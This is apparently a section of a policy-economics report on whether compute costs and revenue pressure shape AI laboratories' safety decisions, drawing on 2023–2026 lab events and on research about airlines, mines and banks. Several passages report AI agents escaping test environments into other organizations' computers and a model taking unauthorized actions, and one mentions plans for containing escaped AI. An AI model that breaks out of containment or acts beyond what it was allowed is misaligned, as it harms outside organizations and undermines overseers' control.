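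Moving compute from capability research to customers is a weak substitute for safety research. Gan calculates the effects of small changes for a laboratory that has already raised its safety share to 14.8% of compute. Moving one percentage point of compute from capability research to customers would lower the chance of catastrophe by about 0.35 percentage points, while moving one point from customers to safety research would lower it by about 1.4 points, four times as much.

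Figures from two laboratories give mixed evidence on whether revenue pressure shifts compute to customers. OpenAI's research share fell from about three-quarters of its compute spending in 2024 to about half in 2025, which is consistent with such a shift. Anthropic moved in the opposite direction. Paying customers accounted for at most 38% of its compute spending in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026, even though its sales were growing fast.

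Anthropic could probably have sold more, since demand exceeded its capacity, but it described itself to investors as "first and foremost a research lab". Gan concludes that Anthropic values using chips for research more than the revenue they would earn from customers, partly because it wants to stay ahead of its rivals. Despite needing revenue, Anthropic has put most of its compute into uses other than serving paying customers, including free users and internal work as well as research.

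A laboratory can use more compute for research even as research's share of its total compute falls. When OpenAI's research share fell from three-quarters to half, its total compute had to grow by only 50% to keep the amount used for research unchanged. Given how fast OpenAI was adding compute, the total almost certainly grew by more. In Gan's model, a laboratory's compute grows at the same rate whatever its customers pay, but in practice sales help to pay for the next data center and attract investors to finance it. Serving customers can therefore slow research one year but speed it up the next.

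Revenue pressure could also lead laboratories to serve customers with chips taken from safety work instead of capability research. Safety accounted for about 6% of Anthropic's research compute in one week of 2026, by the company's rough estimate, so moving even a small amount of compute could be a large cut to safety work. In Gan's example, if more than a fifth of the compute moved to customers came from safety research and the rest from capability research, the chance of catastrophe would rise, even though the next model would arrive later.

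## Release and safety decisions under financial pressure

The rest of the argument is that a need for revenue speeds up releases and that faster releases reduce safety work. The evidence for both claims comes from individual laboratory decisions that became public through company statements, leaks and departing employees. Companies seldom admit to cutting safety work for money, so the timing of a decision matters as well as the reason they gave for it.

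### Compute for OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI set up the Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, but closed the team less than a year later. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said it never received close to that amount. A New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1–2% of compute, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*.

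Spread evenly, the promise came to 5% of that compute a year, but one source told Kahn that OpenAI never said whether it would divide the compute evenly or provide a tiny share at first and most of it in the fourth year. Teams could also ask for extra chips between quarterly budget meetings, but OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

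Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote after resigning that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His comment suggests commercial pressure, but Kahn's sources also described a power struggle. Five of them said the compute shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike that the company had to keep raising the level of its safety work. They planned to emphasize testing models under development more than theoretical work about future ones.

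Cheaper compute doesn't seem to have helped OpenAI's Superalignment team. H100 rental prices fell between 2023 and 2024, but by most accounts the team's compute shortage worsened over the same months. OpenAI's long contracts may have kept its costs from falling as fast. Still, Superalignment was competing with other teams for the same chips, and a lower price would have made their projects cheaper too.

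### Shorter safety tests in 2025

Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) summarized an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. The newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), they said OpenAI was also putting fewer resources into reducing the risks that tests revealed. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023.

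OpenAI told the Financial Times that automated tests had made its evaluations faster. Automation could explain some of the time saved, but not why fewer resources went into reducing risks.

Press reports linked the change to competition from Google, Meta and xAI, and the timing fits both competitive and financial pressure. OpenAI was not about to run out of money, since eleven days before the report it had announced a $40 billion funding round, then the largest by a private company. But the tests took place before most of that money arrived, and a company raising money also wants new products to show investors.

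### Safety policies that refer to competitors

OpenAI published a new version of its safety framework a few days after the Financial Times report. Goldman and Kahn (2025) noted in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI also wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

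Anthropic made a larger change ten months later. Since 2023 it had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, relies instead on a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside reviews. According to The Next Web, the new policy commits the company only to matching its competitors' safety efforts.

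GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes Anthropic's main justification as a collective action problem, in which the danger depends on what every developer does and a company that slows down alone falls behind. An Anthropic executive told TIME, as quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". In July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still had an appendix on competitors.

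Both companies referred to rivals in these policies, and Anthropic cited the risk of falling behind rather than its compute bill. If that was its only reason, cheaper compute for everyone would not have saved the pledge. But rivalry is also easier to admit, because a company can blame its competitors and say it had no choice. A promise to stop training could also have reduced the sales Anthropic needs to meet its minimum payments to cloud companies. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic predicted in a paper that companies would have to make hard safety decisions under "competitive and geopolitical pressures", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*.

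### Looser safeguards before Anthropic's share sale

In early September 2026, Anthropic released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models whose safeguards interfered less often. It said the safeguards would intervene 85% less often on medical and biology questions and, for some users, about 60% less often in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that customers had complained about refusals, cost and a requirement to let Anthropic store their data. Anthropic replaced the storage requirement with a monitoring system that does not need stored data.

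This decision fits commercial pressure better than any other in this section. Anthropic was responding to customers, and Axios expected it to publish its prospectus as soon as the following week. Mowshowitz describes the third quarter as a rough patch in which users disliked several of Anthropic's models and were impressed by OpenAI's new model, Astra. He also lists storing customers' data among Fable's problems.

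Safeguards can intervene less often without providing less protection. Suppose they stop 100 of every 1,000 biology questions, and only two of those 100 are dangerous. An 85% reduction leaves 15 interventions, which could still include both dangerous questions if the filter has become more accurate. If Anthropic had only raised the threshold for intervening, the filter might now miss one or both. We can't tell which happened from the number of interventions alone.

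OpenAI took a stricter approach in the same week, even though it was losing far more money. It warned that Astra's safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow or stop users' tasks, and it initially limited the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers. Losses alone therefore don't explain how much each company gave up for safety.

### Models and training held back in 2026

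Both companies also delayed models in the second half of 2026. The delays followed a series of incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments and into other organizations' computers, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

| When | Company | What it delayed | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Release of Astra | Possible "critical" ability to carry out cyberattacks |
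| August | OpenAI | Some training, for two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in |
| Summer | Anthropic | Training of unreleased models, for several weeks | Two incidents reported in late July |
| By November | Anthropic | General release of some new models | Misuse filters below the standard it wanted |
| By November | Anthropic | Full internal use of one model | More testing and stronger monitoring |
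| November | Anthropic | Start of its next model's training, for at least six weeks | Better security and alignment |

OpenAI slowed Astra's release while it was burning cash quickly and weeks before it asked investors for more. A company worried mainly about its next funding round would probably hurry. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities outstripped safety. But the delay was short. By September 1, about three weeks after it was first reported, OpenAI was announcing that most users would soon have the model.

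A visible pause can also help a company that needs investors and regulators to trust it. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes the two laboratories as competing to look attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers left. The incidents also alarmed people inside the laboratories. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the Hugging Face break-in had started a broader shift in thinking about how to scale safely (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026).

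In mid-August, Anthropic said its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. About two weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused some training of unreleased models. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, and its product teams had stopped developing new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each team had to meet security criteria before resuming its previous work. New features bring in sales, so stopping work on them had a commercial cost, which Anthropic accepted in the months before its share sale.

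The government also caused some delays. In June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, as Lawfare recounts in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that investors and executives complained of ad hoc decisions. A release can therefore be delayed for reasons unrelated to a laboratory's finances or its own caution.

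### The six-week delay to Anthropic's next model

Dario Amodei announced on November 30 that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, from November to January. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported that no particular incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if its safety work was not far enough along. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported that more than 100 technical employees moved from capability work to alignment and other safety projects.

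*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, so the company now gives up about as much progress in a six-week delay as it would have in a twelve-week delay the year before.

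The financial cost looks much smaller. If the delay postpones a launch by six weeks, the earlier estimate for a delay of 60 to 90 days implies a loss of about $2.1 billion, less than 1% of the money Anthropic had available. The company had also just completed its share sale. The timing fits the view that money gives a laboratory room to be careful, although the summer's incidents and the prospect of new laws could have led to the same decision.

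Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Other news may have moved the price, but a delay to the next model clearly did not cause a collapse. Shareholders would also have trouble forcing the company to hurry. According to its prospectus, Anthropic has a legal duty to balance their financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. A company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake can elect most of the directors. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, so a great deal depends on the founders' judgment.

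Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had given up revenue or much of its commercial lead "at many points" for the sake of its mission. One likely example is the business it lost in early 2026, when the Defense Department cut its use of Claude after Anthropic refused some military uses. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the department with models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026).

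Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that the record is so consistent. He argues that Anthropic only sometimes does the right thing when doing so hurts the company, and that in other cases it had less choice than outsiders could see. The 2026 delays support part of Amodei's claim, but they do not show how Anthropic would behave if it were short of money, because it had plenty of cash throughout.

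### Powerful models that laboratories use but do not sell

By late November, Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Many employees no longer believed the models could be released safely, and some feared executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us".

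A laboratory with large bills has a reason to sell its best model as soon as it can, so a decision to hold that model back is evidence against the simple argument that financial pressure speeds up releases. The decision could still be partly commercial. When chips are scarce, a laboratory may prefer not to offer a model that takes a lot of compute to run, and a weaker model may be enough to keep its customers.

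Withholding a model from release also leaves some of its risk in place, because the laboratory can still use it internally. In August, Anthropic described an internal system, "Model 2", that its staff used heavily for coding, data generation and work by AI agents. It had no plans to release the model, which it told Axios was one of many exploratory versions. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and was less confident in its assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

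Pressure to earn revenue mostly affects when a laboratory sells a model, while pressure to outpace rivals affects how soon its own researchers use the model to build the next one. A laboratory that uses a powerful model internally without selling it is giving up revenue but still racing, so lower chip prices would do little to change that choice.

### Resignations

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Fortune, 2026). In the reported remarks, he did not blame compute bills. Marks, another researcher whom Fortune (2026) quoted, said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

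David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company by early October. He called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. Robinson's remark is evidence of a problem, but it doesn't establish whether the cause was a shortage of money, racing with competitors or poor management.

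OpenAI had already lost several other people who worked on safety. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) noted that the company dismantled its mission alignment team in February. By August, the team's former head, Joshua Achiam, had left, as had Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams. People leave companies for many reasons, and news coverage rarely includes employees who are content at work.

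In 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back former employees' vested shares if they criticized the company. Altman said OpenAI had never done this and he was embarrassed by the clause. Several of Kahn's sources on Superalignment stayed anonymous because they feared losing their shares. More employees may therefore have been unhappy than public complaints from that period suggest.

The threat of resignations can make a laboratory more careful. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost more researchers without its August pause. Amodei says many people joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that other companies became interested in them after job candidates brought them up. A laboratory that cuts safety work to save money might therefore have to pay more to recruit and keep staff.

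### Proposals to slow down together

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow the development of frontier AI if necessary. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter within hours. Worry about the pace of development extends beyond laboratories with large losses, since the signatories from Google DeepMind and Meta work for groups with large profits from other businesses.

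In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September essay, Amodei (2026) blamed a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" for making the risks worse. Yet the following month, on Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic told investors that it would not slow down alone. In the same document, Anthropic warned them about AI's dangers. Its risk factors run to 69,800 words, more than four times as many as Meta's, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.

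Five weeks after filing the prospectus, Anthropic announced that it was delaying its next model without waiting for others to do the same. This is consistent with the prospectus if Anthropic will accept a short delay alone but not a long one. Mowshowitz also thought that the company was understating to investors how much it would sacrifice for safety. If so, the prospectus is a poor guide to what Anthropic will do, at least while it has plenty of cash.

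Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days applies only to using a new model for AI research. A laboratory could still sell the model during the wait, so it would lose much less revenue than if it delayed the release for the same period. The main drawback is that work on the next model would start later. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposed waiting period in the AI Futures Project's takeoff model. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. In his September essay, Amodei wrote of gaining "an extra year or two". Cheaper compute might shrink the effect further, since a laboratory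 could run more experiments with the old model while it waited.

Other critics want a much longer delay. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that AI might reach a dangerous level within six more generations of Claude, and six waits of 14 days add up to at most 84 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years and an agreement with China, and that companies should pause AI research as soon as possible. Amodei rejects a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

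Amodei also discusses how a government could slow development, either by limiting the compute that laboratories use for AI research or by blocking the training and deployment of models that lack matching safeguards. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei prefers the second option because it rewards companies for making their models safer. Limiting compute is closer to the legal limit in the contest model, where cheaper chips do reduce laboratories' bills.

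### Comparing laboratories by exposure to supplier margins

If supplier margins strongly affect safety, laboratories that pay more in margins should tend to have worse safety records. The table compares five American laboratories. Its last column comes from an independent assessment described by Axios. In that assessment, the gap between the top three and the others was wide and growing.

| Laboratory | Main source of compute | Supplier margins it pays | What covers its costs | Safety rating |
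|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Rented Nvidia chips | Nvidia's and the cloud companies' | Sales and investors | Upper group |
| Anthropic | Rented TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia chips | Several chip makers' and cloud companies' | Sales and cash from investors | Upper group |
| Google DeepMind | Google's TPUs | Broadcom's and component makers' | Google's profits | Upper group |
| xAI | Nvidia chips that SpaceX owns | Nvidia's | SpaceX, including its rental income | Lower group |
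| Meta | Chips in Meta's data centers, many from Nvidia | Mainly Nvidia's | Advertising profits | Lower group |

The two laboratories that rent most of their compute are in the upper group. xAI and Meta, which don't rent most of theirs from outside cloud companies, are in the lower group. Both have risk management frameworks, but the assessment found no commitments to safety monitoring and no evidence that they invest more than minimally in safety research.

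xAI is a useful case because its owner gains from expensive compute. SpaceX's rental income could have paid for a great deal of safety testing, but Musk's stated priority was more compute for training. xAI had also released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a safety report and published one the following month, when it was already competing hard with larger laboratories.

Five companies are too few to show that renting compute makes a laboratory safer, or that it does no harm. If an assessor picked three of the five at random for the upper group, OpenAI and Anthropic would both be in it 30% of the time. The companies also differ in their founders' aims, their products and their past incidents, any of which could affect safety more than the source of their chips.

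Guidelight AI Standards, a nonprofit, graded five laboratories on their published plans for containing an escaped AI system. According to ZURB, OpenAI did best, with three points out of five, mostly because it had paused work and described what it did, while Anthropic and Meta did worst. ZURB also quoted a lawyer who said that a company that makes a very specific promise and breaks it could face a claim for deceptive marketing, so some laboratories may do more than they publish. Because the grades are based on published plans, they measure openness as well as safety.

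### Google's record

Google is the best comparison because DeepMind uses chips Google designs and its parent company could cover its losses for years. Google still pays outside suppliers but faces far less financial pressure than OpenAI.

Google has still released products early. Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that a Google executive had overruled a risk assessment that found its chatbot Bard was not ready for release. Google said that responsible AI remained a top priority. The company was trying to catch up with ChatGPT, which had come out a few months earlier and seemed to threaten its search business.

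In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before it published a model card, the document that describes a model's abilities and safety tests. Google told TechCrunch that the first version was experimental and that the documentation would follow. Google was among the most profitable companies in the world, yet it reported late within a few months of xAI, a young company with large costs.

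The events of 2026 support the same conclusion. Johnson reported that models from Google and Meta had also escaped from test environments, but OpenAI and Anthropic were the first leading laboratories to announce training pauses, and neither had another business to support it. Google's incidents may have been less serious, or it may have paused some work without saying so. Semafor reported that Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, had suggested earlier in the year that no AI company could slow down alone without regulation. Amodei said much the same, although their companies' compute bills differed.

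Google's record suggests that a laboratory can release early or report late even when it doesn't face a heavy compute bill. Competition explains these cases better than compute costs do, but Google was competing partly to protect its income from search. A laboratory can therefore feel pressure to commercialize because of revenue it might lose as well as bills it has to pay.

High rental prices also affect companies that own their chips. When accelerators are scarce, Google could rent a TPU to a customer such as Anthropic if DeepMind did not use it. If an hour on the TPU costs Google $1 to provide and a customer would pay $2, using that hour for safety research costs Google $2 in lost rent. A fall in rental prices would therefore make an hour of safety research cheaper for Google even if its own costs stayed the same, and would make an hour of capability research cheaper by the same amount.

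Following one laboratory over time would avoid many of the differences between companies. A successful public offering in 2027 could give OpenAI several years of cash. If it then waited longer before releasing models, while its rivals kept releasing at the same pace, that would be good evidence that its need for money had been shortening its safety work. If all the laboratories slowed at once, a new law or another serious incident would be a more likely cause.

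## Financial strain and safety in other industries

Five laboratories and a few years of releases are too little evidence to tell whether money problems make a company less safe. Economists have studied how safety changes when companies run short of money and when they face more competition, using decades of records on thousands of airlines, mines, factories and banks. Cheaper compute could give laboratories both more money and stronger rivals, so the two kinds of evidence may suggest opposite effects on safety.

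### Airline profits and accidents

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) compared the accidents of 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986 with each airline's operating margin the year before. The comparison controlled for the number and length of flights, foreign and Alaskan routes, and general changes in safety over time. An airline whose margin was 7.6 percentage points higher had 7.4% fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42.

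Good managers might produce both high profits and safe flights, which would create this pattern even if money had no effect. So Rose also compared each airline with itself in other years, and the link became stronger. A bigger weakness is that accidents are rare. The sample contains 726 airline-years with about 1.3 accidents each, and the main estimate falls just short of the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Rose cites a study of 105 airlines by Evans that found almost the same effect with a wider margin of error. Earlier studies of fewer airlines found little correlation.

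The link between profits and accidents comes mostly from smaller airlines. Rose found no clear link at the largest ones, perhaps because federal inspectors watched them more closely or because these airlines could raise money more easily.

Halving Nvidia's prices might have saved Anthropic 8% to 15% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. If Rose's main estimate applied to Anthropic, a gain of that size would be associated with roughly 7% to 14% fewer accidents. That reduction would be worthwhile, but it is small compared with the differences between laboratories' safety practices.

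Phillips and Sertsios (2013), in *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?*, found that airlines in financial distress mishandled more baggage and had fewer on-time arrivals, both aspects of quality that passengers notice. They allowed for the possibility that bad service causes distress, and found that bankruptcy affected quality differently from distress. However, mishandled baggage is a poor proxy for crashes. Passengers notice bad service at once but can't see a skipped inspection, so an airline short of cash may find safety easier to cut.

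A later study by Madsen found a more complicated link with profits. Across 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, accidents were most likely when an airline was close to its profit target. According to BYU, the likelihood of an accident fell by 7% for every 10% that results were above or below the target. An airline just below its target may be able to reach it by trimming maintenance or training, while one far below gains little from doing so. Anthropic, which was close to breaking even in the third quarter and now reports to shareholders, may be more tempted than OpenAI to reach a target by cutting safety work.

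### Debt, lenders and workplace injuries

Workplace injuries are far more common than plane crashes, so researchers can measure smaller effects. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) matched US injury records to the accounts of 2,251 companies for 2002 to 2009. When a company's ratio of debt to assets rose by 22 percentage points, its injury rate the next year was higher by 5.6% of the average rate. Injuries that kept someone off work rose by 6.5%. Cash holdings and cash flow had no clear effect once Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time.

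Debt can be a sign of other problems, so the study also looked at three events that changed companies' cash for reasons largely unrelated to safety. The table shows the estimated effect of a cash gain or loss equal to 14.6% of a company's assets.

| Event | Companies affected | Change in injury rate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday of 2004 | Those that could bring foreign profits home cheaply | −8.7% | These companies may differ from others in ways the records miss |
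| Credit crisis of 2007–2008 | Those with a lot of debt falling due | +11.9% | Injury trends already differed before the crisis |
| Oil price swings of the 2000s | Oil companies that also owned other businesses | −8.4% when oil prices rose | Only 19 oil companies |

The actual cash changes in the tax holiday and the credit crisis were less than a third of that size, and injuries changed by only 2% to 3%. The effects of the tax holiday and oil prices were stronger in companies with more debt. All three tests have flaws, but they would agree by chance only if a different coincidence had affected each one.

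Filer and Golbe, by contrast, found in 2003 that companies with more debt had fewer safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that the sample was small, and that a company can cut safety spending in ways that injure workers but break no rules.

*Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that workplace injuries and illnesses rose after companies broke a covenant, a condition in a loan contract that gives lenders more power when the borrower breaches it. The study attributes the rise to lenders' pressure to cut costs, although lenders also have reasons to favor caution. A company that breaks a covenant is often in trouble already, so the lenders' influence is hard to separate from the effects of that trouble.

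This finding gives less reason to hope that lenders will make a laboratory more patient, although a serious AI accident would threaten a loan's repayment far more than a worker's injury does.

### Changes in the price of fuel and metal

Jet fuel is the closest match to compute in this research. It makes up 20% to 30% of an airline's operating costs, and its price depends on world markets. Stamolampros (2022), in *Economic Pressures on Airlines’ Safety Performance*, compared monthly fuel prices with 1,628 accidents and serious incidents at US airlines between 1990 and 2014. Three months after a 10% rise in fuel prices, accidents were 8% to 9% higher, or almost one more every two months.

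Stamolampros also looked for the cause and found that when fuel prices rose by 10%, airlines committed about 13% more violations of workplace safety rules per inspection, while their employees' satisfaction did not clearly change. This suggests that managers cut corners, although workplace rules mainly protect staff rather than passengers.

The fuel result is less certain than it looks because it is statistically significant only with a three-month delay, and every airline faced the same prices, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. The estimated effect is also surprisingly large. If fares stay the same, a 10% rise in fuel prices reduces an airline's margin by 2 to 3 percentage points, which on Rose's main estimate would increase accidents by only 2% to 3%. Stamolampros's estimate has a margin of error from about 2% to 14%, so the two studies are compatible if the true effect is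 near the bottom of that range.

*Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) found the opposite in US metal mines from 1983 to 2016. Metal prices depend on world markets, so they change a mine's income for reasons unrelated to how well it is managed. When the price of a mine's metal rose by 10%, injuries per full-time worker rose by about 1.5% in the next quarter, and violations of safety rules rose by about 1.3%. The mine had more money, but stopping work for training or repairs cost it more in lost sales.

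To isolate the effect of money, Charles and colleagues studied mines whose owner also had a mine producing a different metal. If silver becomes more expensive, the owner of a silver mine has more cash to spend on its gold mine, but an hour of lost work at the gold mine costs no more than before. A 10% rise in the price of the metals from the owner's other mines reduced injuries by about 0.2%. The price of a randomly chosen metal that the owner did not produce had no effect, which is consistent with the cash being responsible.

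Mines hire when prices rise, and new workers have more accidents, which could explain part of the increase in injuries. But injuries rose among experienced workers too. Workers may also report more injuries when they feel secure in their jobs, although severe injuries, which are hard to hide, increased as well.

Expensive fuel made work more dangerous at airlines, and expensive metal did the same at mines, even though the airlines had less cash and the mines had more. Expensive fuel leaves an airline with less to spend on safety, but it also reduces the profit lost when a plane is grounded for repairs. Expensive metal gives a mine more to spend on safety, but it also increases the profit lost when work stops. The shortage of cash seems to matter more for airlines, and the lost profit for mines.

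One reason may be that airlines tend to carry heavy debts, while many mines belong to a group that can lend them money. A 10% rise in the price of metal increased injuries by about 0.7% at mines whose owners had no other mines, compared with 1.6% at mines in a group. The difference is just short of statistically significant at the 5% level, but its direction is what one would expect if extra cash helps safety more where money is tight.

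Cheaper compute would likewise give a laboratory more cash and make each sale more profitable. Suppose the cost of serving customers fell 20% for both Anthropic and OpenAI, and neither company cut its prices. For each dollar of sales lost to a delay, Anthropic would then lose 88 cents in profit instead of 85, and OpenAI would lose 54 cents instead of 43. OpenAI would have more money to pay for a delay, but it would also lose considerably more profit during one.

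New money from investors is more like cash from a sister mine, because it pays for safety work without making each day of sales more valuable. By this reasoning, a share sale should do more for safety than a chip discount that provides the same extra cash. The advantage shrinks if the investor ties the money to sales targets, as Amazon did with most of its 2026 offer to Anthropic.

### Competition, banks and vehicle inspections

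Banks are the best-known case for the view that competition makes companies take more risks. Governments insure deposits, so depositors have little reason to avoid a risky bank. A bank with few competitors still has reason to be careful, because it would lose years of future profits if it failed. In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, Keeley (1990) argued that growing competition reduced those future profits and led US banks to take more risks, which helps explain why serious problems appeared in the 1980s.

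Keeley's 1988 working paper covers 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. Banks with more market power held more capital, a cushion against losses, and paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, a sign that depositors considered them safer. Keeley measured market power as the market value of a bank's assets relative to their value in its accounts. The main threat to the result is that good management can also raise this ratio.

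If laboratories behave like the banks Keeley studied, cheaper compute makes them more careful only when it raises the profits they expect to keep. In the earlier example, where new laboratories entered the market, cheaper compute lowered those profits.

Boyd and de Nicoló's *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (2005) reviewed the research that followed and called the evidence "mixed". It also showed that a lack of competition can increase risk, because banks with market power charge borrowers higher interest rates, which leads those borrowers to take bigger risks.

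Suppose a company borrows $100 for a year and can choose between two projects. A safe project returns $120, while a gamble returns $130 half the time and nothing otherwise. If the gamble fails, the company cannot repay the loan, so the lender bears the loss.

| Interest rate | Profit from the safe project | Average profit from the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $15.00 | $12.50 |
| 15% | $5.00 | $7.50 |

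At the higher rate, the company chooses the riskier plan. A chip supplier's high margin could push a laboratory toward risk in the same way, because a large compute bill reduces the profit from a cautious plan, and other people bear much of the loss if a risky plan fails.

Keeley's argument is about competition between banks, while the example is about how a bank's market power affects its customers. A laboratory competes with other laboratories and is also a customer of the chip makers. More competition among chip makers could therefore make laboratories safer, even though more competition among laboratories makes them less safe.

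Low profits can also make a company more cautious. *Competition and Risk Taking in Banking* presents a model in which banks with thin margins make less risky loans because they are closer to failure. These banks still fail more often, because they have less profit to absorb losses and strong competition can reduce their incentive to build up capital.

The San Francisco Fed (2024) found that the prospect of future profits can help a bank withstand changes in interest rates, but helps less if depositors rush to withdraw their money, as they did at Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. A laboratory that depends on new investment is similarly vulnerable if investors refuse to fund it.

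There is little sign that competition harms airline safety. The US government stopped controlling fares and routes in 1978, which brought in new competitors. Rose found no rise in accident risk afterwards. Stamolampros found fewer accidents in months when a few airlines dominated the market, but the result was not significant at the 5% level.

Competition did more harm in vehicle emissions testing, where customers want an easy pass. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 inspection stations in New York State. Stations with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. Areas with many stations may differ in other ways, so part of the pattern could have another cause. Rules limited competition on price, which gave stations more reason to compete by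 being lenient.

Competition seems to do the most harm when customers gain from lower standards and someone else suffers. Airline passengers want safe flights, but drivers gain from a lenient emissions test because failing means paying for repairs that mostly benefit other people. AI customers fall somewhere between, since businesses want reliable models but complain when safeguards block legitimate requests. If weaker safeguards helped someone carry out an attack, people other than the customer would suffer most.

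### Limits of the comparison

Rose needed nearly 1,000 accidents to detect a modest effect. Observing five AI laboratories for five years would give only 25 laboratory-years, and "AI accident" has no agreed definition. Laboratories also decide which incidents to publish. Rose had the same problem with minor airline incidents, which large airlines reported more often when their profits were higher. A rise in published AI incidents could likewise mean that a laboratory has become more open.

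Most of this research also counts frequent, limited harms, so its results may not apply to rare disasters. Rose found a stronger link with profits for fatal accidents than for all accidents, but the estimate was less precise. High profits do not guarantee safety. In 2005, when BP was one of the world's most profitable companies, an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. Cohn and Wardlaw note that US investigators partly blamed a decision to save money by not replacing a worn valve.

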